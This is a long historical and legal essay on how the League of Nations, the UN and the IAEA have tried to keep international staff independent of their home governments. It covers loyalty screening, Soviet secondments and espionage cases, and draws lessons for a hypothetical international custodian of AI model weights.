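# Keeping international staff independent of their home states: the UN rule, the UNSCOM spying affair and the custody of AI model weights

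## The rule that international staff serve no government, 1919 to 1957

International civil servants work for an international organisation and answer to it alone. They promise to take no instructions from outside it, including from their own governments. The rule is about a century old. It matters most in organisations that rival states entrust with sensitive work, such as inspecting weapons plants or storing nuclear material, because they have to recruit nationals of those same states, which distrust one another.

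An international body that held the weights of advanced AI models would be in the same position. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computers can run the model. Several states might agree to place weights in escrow with an international body, the custodian, which would hand them over only when agreed conditions were met. Each of the custodian's engineers and guards would have a home state, meaning the state they are nationals of or whose service they came from. The custodian would need a way to keep them from working for that state.

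Some contracts tie a staff member to the home state more closely than nationality does. In a secondment, a government lends an international body an official who has a post at home to return to. A cost-free expert is a specialist who works for an international body while a government pays the salary (UN documents also use the term "gratis personnel"). Both arrangements give the organisation skills it might not otherwise find or afford, and leave the government with influence over the person.

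International staff can be disloyal by following their home state's instructions, for example to delay an inspection or soften a report, or by doing the job as the organisation wants but passing what they learn to their government. These call for different safeguards, because colleagues may notice when outside instructions change the work, but a leak leaves the work unchanged. Leaks would be the greater danger for a custodian of AI model weights, because weights are information and a thief can copy them while leaving the original in place. Leaks were also central to the affair of the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), the weapons inspectorate in Iraq. Newspapers reported in 1999 that the United States had used UNSCOM to eavesdrop on the Iraqi state.

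### The League of Nations and Eric Drummond

The secretaries of nineteenth-century diplomatic conferences usually came from the host country. French officials ran the services of the Paris conference of 1865, and British diplomats ran those of the London conferences of 1867 and 1871. *The international civil service* (Tavadian, 2024), a doctoral thesis by a lawyer who has worked for the UN and NATO, traces the permanent offices that followed to a wish for centralisation. At a telegraph conference in Vienna in 1868, for instance, the Swiss delegate complained that national administrations were charging different rates for the same traffic because they were working from the decisions of different conferences. He wanted one office to collect and circulate the information. Governments were not yet looking for a neutral go-between, and the staff of the commissions that managed the Rhine and the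 Danube took instructions from their own governments. The Danube commission moved some way towards the later model from 1878, when its member states recognised the staff as international and let the commission appoint them.

The League of Nations, founded in 1919, broke with this practice, although its Covenant gave little sign of the change. Article 6 provided for little more than a Secretary-General and whatever staff he might require. The Paris Peace Conference gave the post to the British diplomat Eric Drummond (Burley, 2019, *The independence of the international civil service, 1919-2019*). He began in a small London office with a staff of three and, according to the historian Gram-Skjoldager in *From the League of Nations to the United Nations*, a more or less free hand. He wanted people who would be "solely the servants of the League", rather than officials borrowed from governments,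 as in some of the older unions. He divided the Secretariat into sections by subject and mixed nationalities within each section.

The victorious great powers dominated the early Secretariat, but its staff gradually became more mixed. It had officials of 15 nationalities in 1920 and 43 in 1938, and over the same years the share of member states with a national on the staff rose from 36 to 62 per cent. Drummond also had to defend his control over hiring. The Covenant let him choose the staff with the approval of the League Council, the counterpart of today's Security Council. At the 1920 Assembly, the South African delegate proposed that two Council members should sit with him on a committee to approve every new appointment, which would have given governments a direct say in hiring. Drummond successfully opposed the proposal.

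In May 1920 a report by the British statesman Arthur Balfour called for staff with a sense of "international allegiance", as Tavadian notes. Drummond's staff regulations of 1922 then made officials responsible to the Secretary-General alone and forbade them to seek or receive instructions from any other authority. Officials could not hold political office or a side job without the Secretary-General's consent, and could not accept honours or decorations while in service. The regulations also covered information, requiring officials to keep the League's confidential business strictly secret.

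The League's rule bound its staff, but no government had promised anything in return. The Covenant gave officials only one protection, diplomatic immunity while on League business, which the British had proposed so that governments could not interfere with them or take reprisals. Drummond had to negotiate the details with Switzerland, the host country, and the final agreement of 1926 was generous. It made the League's premises inviolable, gave officials above a certain grade immunity from civil and criminal courts, and exempted all officials from tax. But it bound only Switzerland, and during the Second World War France and Spain did not always respect the diplomatic status of League officials trying to leave Europe.

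The rule failed well before that. In the late 1920s and early 1930s, Gram-Skjoldager writes, German and Italian members of staff started taking directions from their foreign ministries and leaking information to Berlin and Rome. The 1922 regulations prohibited both. The League responded in 1932 with a declaration of loyalty, in which every new official had to swear to act with only the League's interests in view and to take no instructions from any government. The declaration seems unlikely to have helped, because it applied only to new recruits, the disloyal officials had already broken a rule with the same content, and the two governments were still free to give directions.

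Another weakness of the regulations was that they made officials responsible to the Secretary-General alone, and so depended on his loyalty to the League. In the summer of 1940, Drummond's successor, the Frenchman Joseph Avenol, reacted to the German invasion of France by claiming that the League had to work with Hitler for the unity of Europe. That policy involved expelling all British staff from the Secretariat.

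### Articles 100, 101 and 105 of the UN Charter

The states that drew up the UN Charter in 1945 kept the League's rule almost word for word and moved it from the staff regulations into the treaty. Under Article 100(1), the Secretary-General and the staff may not seek or receive instructions from any government or other authority outside the organisation in performing their duties. They must also avoid any action that might reflect on their position as international officials responsible only to the organisation.

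The paragraph does not explicitly mention information. An official who chooses on his own to give his embassy a confidential paper has neither sought nor received an instruction. The broad second sentence can be read to cover his conduct, and staff regulations address it expressly, but the drafters of the Charter concentrated on who gives the orders.

Under Article 100(2), each member state undertakes to respect the exclusively international character of the staff's responsibilities and not to seek to influence staff in carrying them out. Tavadian points out that states had never before made such a promise, and Gram-Skjoldager sees the influence of the German and Italian episode in it. Because the wording covers attempts, a government that presses an official breaks its undertaking even if the official refuses. The United Nations repertory of practice, an official digest of how the UN's organs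 have applied each article, treats the states' duty as following from the staff's.

Under Article 101, which deals with recruitment, the General Assembly makes the regulations and the Secretary-General appoints the staff within them. This division of labour was clearer than the one Drummond had fought over in 1920. On paper, at least, Article 101(3) ranks merit above geography. It makes efficiency, competence and integrity the paramount consideration, and also requires "due regard" for recruiting on as wide a geographical basis as possible.

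In 1946 Americans held half of all posts in the Secretariat, and they still held a quarter in 1961. Member states competed for posts because posts meant prestige. Gram-Skjoldager adds that the organisation had a practical motive for employing a multinational staff, which brought a wide range of skills and useful contacts with national elites. Independence requires staff to keep some distance from those same contacts, and she calls the two aims inherently at odds. A rigid quota would make independence harder to protect, since a government that is guaranteed a fixed number of posts will expect to choose who fills them. The advisory board that wrote the first UN code of conduct, in 1954, thought that fixed national quotas would be "extremely harmful" to an international secretariat. The General Assembly later endorsed the principle that no post should be reserved for any one member state. A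 group of experts recommended ways to apply it in the 1980s, but according to the United Nations repertory there was no consensus on their recommendations.

Under Article 105, officials are to have the privileges and immunities they need to do their jobs independently. This functional immunity covers what a person does as an official, while the ordinary law still applies to private conduct. States filled in the details in the 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations, a multilateral treaty that closed the gap left by the League's bilateral deal with Switzerland. Immunity supports the rule on instructions because a government that could arrest UN officials for reports it disliked could influence them without giving any instructions. In 1986 the Secretary-General told the Assembly's budget committee that staff members would remain independent as long as they knew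 that they were protected from interference, prosecution, loss of freedom or death.

Tavadian explains, however, that states grant the immunity in the interest of the organisation rather than the official, and that the organisation can invoke it against a government or waive it, particularly where immunity would impede the course of justice. An official whose own government threatens him therefore depends on his employer's willingness to take up the case.

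### The IAEA Statute: secrets, guards and an oath

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, was founded in 1957. Article VII of its Statute follows the Charter closely. Merit is again the paramount consideration in recruitment, but the Agency must consider members' contributions as well as geography. Large contributors can therefore cite their contributions to argue for more posts, which they cannot do under Article 101(3). Article VII.C adds that the permanent staff should be as small as possible, so an agency that follows it will rely on people who come for a few years and then go back to where they came from.

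Article VII.F contains the independence rule. The Director General and the staff may not seek or receive instructions from any source outside the Agency, which covers companies as well as governments. They must refrain from any action that might reflect on their position. "Subject to their responsibilities to the Agency", they also may not disclose any industrial secret or other confidential information they learn through their official duties. Each member undertakes to respect the international character of the staff's responsibilities and not to seek to influence them.

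The clause on secrets goes beyond Article 100. Inspectors see inside plants whose owners are commercial competitors and whose governments may be military rivals, and a state would be unlikely to let them in without a promise of secrecy. The clause's opening qualification is also necessary, because staff must tell the Agency what they learn, though no one else. An inspector who finds that nuclear material is missing, for example, has to report this confidential information to the Director General.

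The IAEA's staff regulations, in the version printed in *The Provisional Staff Regulations of the Agency* (1975), forbid staff to communicate unpublished information to any person or government, even after they leave. The exceptions are communication in the course of their duties and communication that the Director General has authorised. No organisation could function without these exceptions, but they mean that the rule restrains an individual who leaks and does much less to restrain an inspectorate whose head decides to share material with a government. This distinction became important in the UNSCOM affair, where the inspectors had consented to some of the cooperation with American intelligence.

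Under Article VII.G, the term "staff" includes guards. The Statute does not explain why, but Article IX suggests a reason. The drafters expected states to hand over fissionable material, some of which the Agency would keep in its own depots. The Agency must protect what it holds against unauthorised removal, sabotage and forcible seizure, and must spread its stores so that no one country or region ends up with a large amount. If a depot's guards took orders from the country in which it stood, that country could take the contents whenever it liked, so it makes sense that the ban on outside instructions should cover guards as well as inspectors. Of all the clauses in these treaties, this one comes closest to the situation of a custodian of AI weights. There, the equivalent of a guard would include the system administrator, who could take the weights without physically moving anything.

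All staff also make an oath or declaration. The Director General makes it aloud at a public meeting of the General Conference, the yearly assembly of all members, and other staff make it aloud before the Director General or in writing. They promise to carry out their duties with loyalty, discretion and conscience, to act with only the Agency's interests in view, and to neither seek nor accept instructions about their duties from any government or other outside authority. The oath clearly resembles the League declaration of 1932. It covers secrecy only through the word "discretion", while a separate regulation explicitly bans passing information to governments. An official who leaks might therefore tell himself that he had kept his word because nobody had instructed him, although the promise to act with only the Agency's interests in view should rule that out.

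Two other regulations affect people who come from government service. Staff may accept no favour, gift or remuneration from any government without the Director General's approval, which he may give only in exceptional cases. Governments pay cost-free experts, so an organisation that uses them must either approve the arrangement or keep them outside the category of staff, where the staff regulations and the oath do not automatically apply. The Director General may also appoint people on secondment, and may pay their previous employer for keeping up their pension and health insurance. Anyone who chooses this stays out of the UN pension fund. A seconded official may therefore still have a pension through a government department, although he has sworn to regard only the Agency's interests.

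### The Standards of Conduct and the seconded official

The Standards of Conduct for the International Civil Service, a code for the whole UN system, explains in more detail what the short treaty articles and oaths require. The International Civil Service Advisory Board, a panel of nine experts, issued the first edition in 1954. As Tavadian stresses, it was the report of an internal body and had no binding force. It gained its effect indirectly, because the UN wrote its content into the staff regulations and the administrative tribunals that hear staff disputes occasionally relied on it. Organisations outside the UN system also borrowed from it. Tavadian compared the statutes, staff regulations and codes of 35 international organisations picked at random and found the four principles of the 1954 code (integrity, loyalty, independence and impartiality) in nearly all of them.

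UN Today's *What the ICSC Standards of Conduct mean for you* lists a reissue of the code in 1986 and revisions in 2001 and 2012. The 2012 revision appeared in print as *Standards of Conduct for the International Civil Service* (2013), from the International Civil Service Commission (ICSC), which regulates conditions of service across the UN system.

The Commission replaced that text in 2025, after a working group of its members, the organisations and the staff federations had reviewed it. Garwe (2026), the president of one of those federations, reports in a circular, *Resolution from the UN General Assembly on the Common System*, that the General Assembly approved the new version in a resolution of 30 December 2025, with effect from 1 January 2026. The edition in force is therefore the ICSC's *Standards of conduct for the international civil service* (2025), an annex to the Commission's annual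 report. The Assembly also asked for fuller guidance on preventing conflicts of interest, so the wording may change again. In its *Report of the International Civil Service Commission for 2025* (2025), the ICSC recommends that the governing organs of other bodies put the Standards into effect. The IAEA is one of the 17 organisations that have accepted the Commission's statute.

The old and new editions agree that international civil servants are in no sense representatives of governments or proponents of their policies, and that this applies equally to people on secondment from governments and to those "whose services have been made available from elsewhere". The last phrase can cover a cost-free expert, provided that the organisation treats the expert as an international civil servant. Under this rule, a seconded official takes orders from the organisation like any other official, even though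 he will later return to another employer.

Permanent and seconded officials are equal only in their duties. A permanent official can disappoint his home government and keep his career, but a seconded official will return to that government for his next post and promotion, and he knows this while drafting a report that concerns it. During the Cold War, courts began to consider what a government may do to an official whose secondment it wants to end. Under the ICSC text of 2013, governments and organisations should not put staff in positions where their national and international loyalties might conflict, though secondment from an interested government is arguably such a position by design.

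The new edition tightens the rule in several places. Under the ICSC's 2013 wording, officials "should not" seek or accept outside instructions. They now "shall neither seek nor receive" them, which brings the code into line with the Charter. Read literally, "receive" is also stricter than "accept", since an official may receive an instruction without intending to accept it. Officials must now also consider how their conduct may look to others. The code's warning against giving outsiders preferential treatment in their dealings with the organisation now lists representatives of member states among those outsiders.

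The more interesting additions concern what governments do. The 2013 edition warned staff against favouring a third party in the hope of a job with it. The ICSC has now added that governments are to refrain from unduly influencing officials' decisions, including when those officials are seeking employment with them. Staff were already forbidden to lobby government representatives for promotion. Under the new text, governments are also to stay out of recruitment and other career decisions, whether or not the official has asked for help, and are not to back particular candidates. These passages describe fairly exactly how a home state can influence someone without giving an instruction. However, the ICSC writes only that "it is understood" that governments will behave in this way, which is about as much as it can write, because its authority covers the conduct of staff and not of states.

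### No penalty for the state

A staff member who breaks the rule can lose their job. Under the IAEA regulations of 1975, the Director General can end a permanent appointment if the person's conduct falls short of the integrity that the Statute requires, but only after a special advisory board has considered the case. The regulations also allow summary dismissal.

Governments face no comparable penalty. Article 100(2) of the Charter and the last sentence of Article VII.F of the IAEA Statute set out a promise by member states but no penalty for breaking it. Both treaties do have general sanctions. The IAEA General Conference can suspend a member's rights and privileges by a two-thirds majority under Article XIX, and the UN can expel a state that persistently violates the Charter's principles, if the Security Council recommends it and no permanent member objects. These sanctions are meant for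 a state at odds with the whole organisation. It is hard to imagine members voting for one because an embassy had too much informal contact with an inspector, and the states with the most nationals in sensitive posts also tend to be those whose departure would most harm the organisation.

Tavadian argues that Article 100 creates no direct duties between states and officials. States owe their duty to the organisation and to other states, and officials owe theirs to the organisation. He regards this as a protection, because a government that could enforce duties directly against an official in its own courts would have a powerful means of pressure. But officials normally cannot go to court to hold a state to its duty either. Only the organisation can demand that the state comply.

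Organisations have reasons not to complain about interference by states. Tavadian describes how a secretariat that relies on seconded officials may be unable to refuse them without losing an essential part of its workforce, and how one that depends on voluntary contributions may accept the conditions attached to the money, such as hiring the donor's nationals. When the UN did complain, it had little means of making states comply. In the later 1980s the Secretary-General reported that states were showing less respect for officials' immunities and were arresting and detaining staff, and that some had begun to interfere in the contracts between officials and their organisations. The United Nations repertory records that the General Assembly responded year after year by calling on the Secretary-General to act personally and to use whatever measures were available to him.

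The imbalance is greater for leaks. Others can see when a government arrests an official, but the organisation may never find out that an official has been passing documents to his government. If it does, the most it can do by itself is dismiss him. Functional immunity would not cover espionage, so a prosecutor could in principle bring charges. But a dismissed official would normally return to his home state, which has no reason to prosecute him and, if he was on secondment, has a job for him to return to.

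## Tests of the rule in the Cold War, 1949 to 1990

Both sides in the Cold War tested the independence rule. The United States investigated the loyalty of Americans who worked for the UN and pressed for the dismissal of suspected communists. The Soviet Union and its allies lent officials to the UN for a few years at a time and expected them back.

In March 1949 the FBI arrested Valentin Gubitchev, a Soviet engineer on the UN staff, together with Judith Coplon, a Justice Department employee who had been collecting material from FBI files for him. A New York jury convicted Gubitchev in 1950, and the judge suspended his sentence on condition that he leave the country. Over the next few years, however, the American government's main response to the risk of espionage concerned its own nationals at the UN rather than Soviet ones.

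### Loyalty screening of Americans

In 1952 a federal grand jury and a Senate subcommittee questioned American members of the Secretariat about communist activity. Some refused to answer, citing the constitutional privilege against self-incrimination. Trygve Lie, the Norwegian who was the first Secretary-General, dismissed those on temporary contracts and asked a commission of three jurists what to do about those on permanent ones. After the commission reported in November, he dismissed the permanent staff who still would not answer.

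The commission's advice went beyond the people who had refused to testify. According to *Staff of the United Nations Secretariat* (1976), a law-journal article, the jurists wanted the Secretary-General to give the highest priority to keeping out or removing anyone he had reasonable grounds to believe had engaged, was engaging or was likely to engage in subversive activities against the host country. The wording gave the United States, as host, a claim on the staff that no other member state had. The U.S. State Department's *Circular airgram* of February 1953, a dispatch to its posts abroad, welcomed the report as the first impartial statement that the Secretary-General could and should rid the Secretariat of such Americans. The department noted that, until then, he had had to act on whatever authority he believed the staff regulations gave him.

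On 9 January 1953, on the department's initiative, President Truman issued Executive Order 10422 to give the Secretary-General the information he would need. The Office of the Federal Register's text of *Executive Order 10422* (1953), which includes amendments up to 1978, sets out the procedure. The Secretary-General sends the Secretary of State the name of each American he employs or is considering employing. For most posts, the federal personnel office then searches the files of the FBI, military intelligence and any other agency it thinks appropriate. If the search finds derogatory information, the FBI conducts a full field investigation.

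An unfavourable report goes to the International Organizations Employees Loyalty Board, a panel of at least three federal officials created by an amendment of June 1953. The person receives a written statement of the allegations and may answer it, bring a lawyer to a hearing and cross-examine witnesses, as far as security allows. The board then decides whether there is reasonable doubt about the person's loyalty to the United States government. It sends its opinion, which is only advisory, to the Secretary-General through the Secretary of State. The order also let other international organisations join by arrangement, and by 1956 the programme covered more than 3,000 Americans.

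The board's standard suited the UN poorly, because the UN needed staff who were loyal to it and the board tested their loyalty to the United States. The relevant conduct listed in the order included espionage, advocacy of revolution and the unauthorised disclosure of American documents, but not the disclosure of UN documents, so an American who quietly gave Secretariat papers to the State Department would have had no trouble with the board.

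Lie's successor, Dag Hammarskjöld (1961), explained in his Oxford lecture *The International Civil Servant in Law and in Fact* how the UN had tried to reconcile the screening with Article 100. The UN could not run its own investigating agency, so it had to accept information from governments about candidates, but the Secretary-General kept the final decision. If he dismissed someone on a government's bare suspicion, or on a conclusion for which the government withheld the evidence, he would in effect be receiving instructions, which Article 100 forbids. Hammarskjöld said the United States had recognised this principle in its procedures.

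The order only partly supports him. The board gave its reasons "in as much detail as the Board determines that security considerations permit", so a Secretary-General could receive a finding of disloyalty with much of the evidence missing. He was free to disregard the finding, but he would have to defend keeping an employee whom the host government had called disloyal without having seen all the evidence.

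### The tribunal's awards and the 1954 opinion

The dismissed Americans took their cases to the UN Administrative Tribunal, which heard disputes between the UN and its staff. In 1953 it ruled in favor of eleven of them. It did not accept that claiming a constitutional privilege was in itself serious misconduct. Hammarskjöld declined to take back the staff it wanted reinstated, so they received money too. He asked the General Assembly to provide the total of $179,420.

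The American government objected to paying, and the Assembly asked the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, whether the Assembly had a right to refuse. The Court answered in July 1954, in *Effect of Awards of Compensation Made by the United Nations Administrative Tribunal* (1954). It first found that the tribunal was a genuine judicial body rather than a committee advising the Assembly. The tribunal's statute described its judgments as "final and without appeal" and gave it power to order the Secretary-General to reverse a decision. The Assembly could remove a member only if the other members unanimously considered that person unfit.

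The Court then concluded that the tribunal's judgments bound the General Assembly. The Secretary-General signs employment contracts on behalf of the UN, so the UN as a whole is the employer and the losing party, and the Assembly is bound as one of its organs. The Assembly also could not review a judgment on its merits. The states that created the tribunal had considered allowing appeals and decided against it, partly because they feared that delay would damage staff morale. The Assembly could provide for review in future cases, but the Court doubted that a political body could act as a judge, especially when the UN was one of the parties. The Court advised, by nine votes to three, that the Assembly had no right to refuse to pay.

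The opinion removed an indirect way for governments to put pressure on staff. If a majority of the governments in the Assembly could cancel an award, an official who had lost his job because a powerful state wanted him out would have to ask that state and its allies for his compensation. A later case note on the opinion, also called *Effect of Awards of Compensation Made by the United Nations Administrative Tribunal*, identifies the independence of the international civil service as the principle underlying the Court's rulings.

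But the protection was financial. Under the tribunal's original statute, the Secretary-General could pay compensation instead of reinstating someone only in exceptional circumstances. On 9 December 1953, the day it sent its questions to the Court, the Assembly amended the statute to let him pay compensation instead whenever he judged that to be in the UN's interest, and normally capped the amount at two years' net base salary. A government could therefore still get one of its nationals removed from the Secretariat if the Secretary-General gave way, and all the member states would share the cost of the compensation.

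The tribunal's decisions weakened the Commission of Jurists. According to *Staff of the United Nations Secretariat*, the UN's Legal Counsel advised the Secretary-General not to rely on the commission's report at all, partly because the tribunal had invalidated some of its conclusions.

The International Labour Organization's tribunal also took up the underlying question in 1955. David Leff, an American employee of UNESCO, had refused to cooperate with his government's loyalty inquiries, and UNESCO's Director-General treated the refusal as a reason to let him go. In a passage that Tavadian quotes, the tribunal asked what would happen if each of the organisation's seventy-two member states opened such inquiries into its own citizens. The Director-General would have to assist every inquiry and punish anyone who resisted, which would leave all international officials insecure in matters of conscience.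 This reasoning applies whether or not the American accusations were true, because an international employer cannot remain neutral if it helps one member state enforce national loyalty and refuses to help the others.

### The loyalty board in American courts

The screening continued for three decades, until two Americans who wanted to work for UN agencies challenged it. David Ozonoff, a doctor, applied to the World Health Organization (WHO) in 1970 for six months' work on a monograph. The FBI fully investigated his background, the State Department made inquiries abroad, and the government cleared him after several months. When he applied again, American officials told him that he would need a new clearance, and WHO would not proceed without one. According to the federal appeals court judgment in *Ozonoff v. Berzak* (First Circuit, 1984), WHO apparently had no such clearance agreement with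 any other country.

The court found that the order violated the right to free speech as applied to people seeking jobs at WHO. The order's criteria included "advocacy of revolution" and advocacy of sedition, which could cover peaceful argument for radical change, so a careful applicant would avoid saying things that the constitution protects. The government replied that the board's opinions were only advisory, but the judges saw nothing to suggest that international organisations routinely ignored the State Department's findings. They also thought that the government had a weaker interest in a WHO doctor's loyalty than in a defence plant worker's, and that it had identified no concrete harm that the checks prevented.

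In a second case, delay in an advisory procedure was enough to keep an American from taking up a UN appointment. William Hinton, an agriculture graduate who had written several books about China, had advised a grassland project in Inner Mongolia for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) in 1980, 1981 and 1982, and had obtained clearance each time. In 1983 the clearance did not come, and the FAO told him it could not complete his appointment without it. He returned to the project as an employee of the Chinese government instead. A programme meant to guard against disloyalty had thus led him to work for a communist state. His clearance arrived in April 1984, about a week after a judge held a conference on his lawsuit.

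In April 1986 the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, in *Hinton v. Devine* (1986), found that no part of the order was enforceable as written. The whole procedure depended on the term "derogatory information", which was undefined. The board could pass such information to an employer at any stage, even before the person had heard of it or had a chance to answer. Roy (1986), in *U.S. Loyalty Program for Certain UN Employees Declared Unconstitutional*, reports that the court also forbade the government to advise any international organisation about the loyalty of Hinton "or any other United States citizen". The government moved to drop its appeal.

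Both courts based their decisions on the constitutional rights of Americans rather than on the independence of the UN, and both left open whether the President had any power to screen international staff. Nationals of a state without such rights, or without courts willing to enforce them, would have had no comparable way to stop their government from screening them.

In the *Hinton* case, the American government justified screening all Americans employed by international organisations, whatever their job, on the ground that they were "de facto" representatives of the United States. It might have been embarrassed to make this argument at the UN. The Soviet Union had long said much the same about international officials in general.

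### Khrushchev's objection and Hammarskjöld's reply

The Soviet version of the argument led to a confrontation over the Congo. In July 1960 the Security Council authorised Hammarskjöld to give military assistance to the newly independent Congolese government. The government soon split into rival factions with different foreign backers, and the Soviet Union accused him of siding with the West. In September the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, proposed to the General Assembly that three people should replace the Secretary-General, one each from the Western, socialist and neutral states. They would have to act together, so each group would have a veto over the UN's executive as well as its resolutions. The proposal became known as the troika, after the Russian carriage drawn by three horses.

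Khrushchev told the American columnist Walter Lippmann that "while there are neutral countries, there are no neutral men". If he was right, a single Secretary-General would always favour one side, and the fair solution was to give every side its own official. The proposal had a precedent. Hammarskjöld pointed out at Oxford on 30 May 1961 that the first plan for the League's Secretariat had envisaged nine national secretaries, each with a national staff, taking turns to serve the Council.

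Hammarskjöld began his reply by pointing out that the word "neutral" was ambiguous. In the League, neutrality had largely meant staying out of politics. Its officials prepared decisions and carried them out, modelled on British civil servants, who left political choices to ministers. Drummond never addressed the League Assembly. Hammarskjöld argued that critics who wanted that kind of neutrality from the UN were objecting to the Charter itself. Article 98 lets the Assembly and the Security Council give the Secretary-General further tasks, including political ones, and Article 99 lets him bring threats to peace before the Council on his own initiative. The states that wrote the Charter had also rejected a cabinet system, in which several people would have shared these responsibilities.

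He then showed why an official with such tasks cannot avoid taking sides on particular questions. Under the Council's resolution on the Congo, he had to work in consultation with the Congolese government, but he had little guidance once several groups claimed to be that government. He repeatedly asked the Council what to do, but its members often agreed only on a general mandate, and no more specific proposal could win the necessary votes. Refusing to act until they agreed would have spared him criticism, but he would have been abandoning a decision that the Council had lawfully made and never withdrawn.

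Hammarskjöld sought to limit how far an official's own preferences could affect such choices. In his view, an official should look first to the Charter, international law and earlier resolutions. For political judgments, the official could consult governments privately through their missions in New York. Hammarskjöld had also set up advisory committees of states with differing positions for the operations in Egypt and the Congo. The official should report as fully as circumstances allowed and ask for guidance whenever he might get it.

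Some discretion would remain even then, and here Hammarskjöld relied on conscience. International officials may have sympathies and ideals, but like judges, they must recognise these and keep them from influencing what they do. An official who follows the organisation's aims and the law may still come into conflict with some government, which he said would be a sign of neutrality rather than a failure of it. Two weeks later, at a press conference, he granted that there might be no neutral man but said that a man of integrity could still take neutral action.

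This seems a good answer to Khrushchev's claim as he stated it. Even if everyone has opinions, it does not follow that everyone acts on them at work. The comparison with judges is hard to dismiss, because most legal systems depend on judges setting their opinions aside. Hammarskjöld also avoided the weaker defence that international officials are above politics.

Hammarskjöld left open the harder question of how others could tell whether an official was impartial. A judge hears both sides in public and gives reasons that a higher court can examine. Hammarskjöld's committees and reports did something similar for the decisions of a Secretary-General, but they did not show what a junior official did with a file. His remark that conflict can be a sign of neutrality does not help, because a biased official would also come into conflict with the governments he disadvantaged, and might sincerely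 think this showed his neutrality. A state that already distrusted the official would have to rely on his integrity without being able to check it.

The troika would have dealt with distrust by requiring all three sides to consent, but any disagreement among them would have stopped the executive from acting. Such stoppages are a very serious problem for an executive that has to run a peacekeeping force, though they might matter less for a body whose main duty is to keep something locked up. Most member states did not want the troika, and after Hammarskjöld died in a plane crash in September 1961, the Soviet Union accepted U Thant of Burma as the sole acting Secretary-General.

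### Soviet officials on loan

The Soviet Union had more success with ordinary staff. Its nationals generally came to the UN on secondment for fixed terms of a few years, then returned to state service. *Staff of the United Nations Secretariat* found only one Soviet national on a permanent appointment in 1976. The Soviet government also made its nationals hand over much of their UN salaries, so in practice they lived on what their own government allowed them. This largely defeated the salary's purpose of making officials financially independent of their home states.

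In 1945, the commission that prepared the UN's first session concluded that officials could not fully put international interests first if they were "merely detached temporarily from national administrations and dependent upon them for their future". Hammarskjöld quoted this at Oxford because some governments by then wanted seconded officials to make up most of the Secretariat. He accepted that a reasonable number were useful for particular diplomatic or technical tasks, provided that the UN kept them away from assignments where their nationality would be awkward. But he thought that a Secretariat with more than about a third of its staff on short terms would struggle to work as an international body, though he did not explain how he had arrived at that figure.

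According to the United Nations repertory, a later Secretary-General told the Assembly's budget committee in 1986 that independence did not necessarily depend on a permanent appointment, as long as officials answered only to him. That does not address who would decide on their next job, the question that worried the commission of 1945.

The UN had also allowed the communist governments considerable control over who joined its staff. In 1945 most states had rejected a proposal to require the consent of a candidate's government for appointments. By the 1970s, however, consent had become an unwritten requirement for nationals of some member states. According to *Staff of the United Nations Secretariat*, the Secretariat did not seriously consider East European candidates living abroad unless their governments had put them forward.

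The Secretariat extended the appointment of a Czechoslovak official named Levcik for a few months over his government's objections. Even then, its director of personnel wrote to the Czechoslovak mission that the extension was exceptional and that "close consultation" with the Czechoslovak authorities remained the rule. The article suggests that personnel staff may have honestly assumed that Levcik, like every other East European, was on secondment.

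The United States seconded few people, only 18 in December 1974, but it too could make up the difference when people left government service for an international organisation whose salary and benefits were worth less than their federal ones. *Staff of the United Nations Secretariat* described the timing as a redeeming feature, because the government could pay only after the person had left the organisation and returned to a federal job. This prevented employees from drawing two salaries at once, but it also rewarded a return to government and so strengthened the tie to the home state that makes secondment risky.

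### Espionage by UN staff

Some Soviet staff did spy, although dependence on a home government is not proof of spying. In May 1978 the FBI arrested Valdik Enger and Rudolf Chernyayev, Soviet employees of the Secretariat, in New Jersey. They had been paying an American naval officer, who was working with the FBI from the beginning, for secrets about anti-submarine warfare. A third man arrested with them belonged to the Soviet mission and had diplomatic immunity, so he went home. Enger and Chernyayev had only functional immunity, and the court held that it did not protect them. A jury convicted them in October, and the judge sentenced each to 50 years in prison. In April 1979 the United States exchanged them for five Soviet dissidents.

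The case is good evidence that a UN post could serve as cover, because prosecutors had to prove it in open court. It is weaker evidence about the danger to a custodian of AI weights. The two men wanted the US Navy's secrets, as Gubitchev had wanted the FBI's, and their UN jobs mattered because they gave the men a reason to live near New York. The Secretariat held little that the Soviet Union could not learn as a member state, whereas a custodian's staff would work close to the weights, which their own governments might want to steal. The exchange also showed that a state might get its spies back even after a conviction, which makes a long sentence less of a deterrent.

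In 1985 the US Senate's intelligence committee published a study of Soviet staff in the Secretariat, which reported that about a quarter of them were intelligence officers and that the Soviet services could call on others for help. The figure was an assessment by American intelligence agencies, and the study also drew on accounts by defectors. The best known of these defectors was Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet Under-Secretary-General who had secretly worked for the CIA before he defected in 1978.

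Outsiders could not check the figure because the agencies did not publish their evidence, and the American government was then arguing for fewer Soviet officials in New York. The convictions and Shevchenko's account make a substantial Soviet intelligence presence very likely, but they cannot show whether the proportion was a quarter, a tenth or a half. Shevchenko himself had also been passing information to the host country's intelligence service while serving as one of the UN's most senior officials.

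The UN itself disciplined staff for much smaller breaches. In a case from the later 1980s, described in the United Nations repertory, the Secretary-General censured a staff member in writing for circulating an unofficial early version of a government's proposal without saying where it came from. He found that the man had let himself become a channel for unauthorised communication between a delegation and the Secretariat. This breach was fairly easy to discover because colleagues had the document.

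### Who decides when a secondment ends

A seconded official who wants to stay with the UN forces it to choose between the official and the home state. Vladimir Yakimetz, a Soviet translator, did so in 1983. He had joined the UN in 1977 on a five-year contract that described him as seconded from his government, and he later moved to a planning post. The UN had extended his contract to December 1983. In February 1983 he applied for asylum in the United States and told the Soviet mission that he was resigning from all his posts in the Soviet government. His superiors thought well of his work and had wanted to keep him, but the Secretariat put him on paid leave, barred him from the building and let the contract run out.

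Yakimetz argued that he had a right to fair consideration for a permanent post. The General Assembly had decided in 1982 that staff with five years' good service on fixed-term contracts should receive "every reasonable consideration" for a career appointment. In 1984 a majority of the Administrative Tribunal ruled against him in Judgment No. 333. It held that a secondment gives the official no expectation of staying on, because the UN and the official cannot extend it without the government's consent. It also accepted that the Secretary-General had considered him for a career appointment, although nobody had clearly told him so at the time.

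The case reached the International Court through a review procedure that the Assembly had added to the tribunal's statute after the 1954 opinion. The Court could consider only whether the tribunal had failed to exercise its jurisdiction or had misread the Charter. In May 1987 it found unanimously that the tribunal had exercised its jurisdiction, and by eleven votes to three that the tribunal had not misread the Charter. The Court therefore left the ruling in place without giving its own view of whether the UN had treated Yakimetz fairly.

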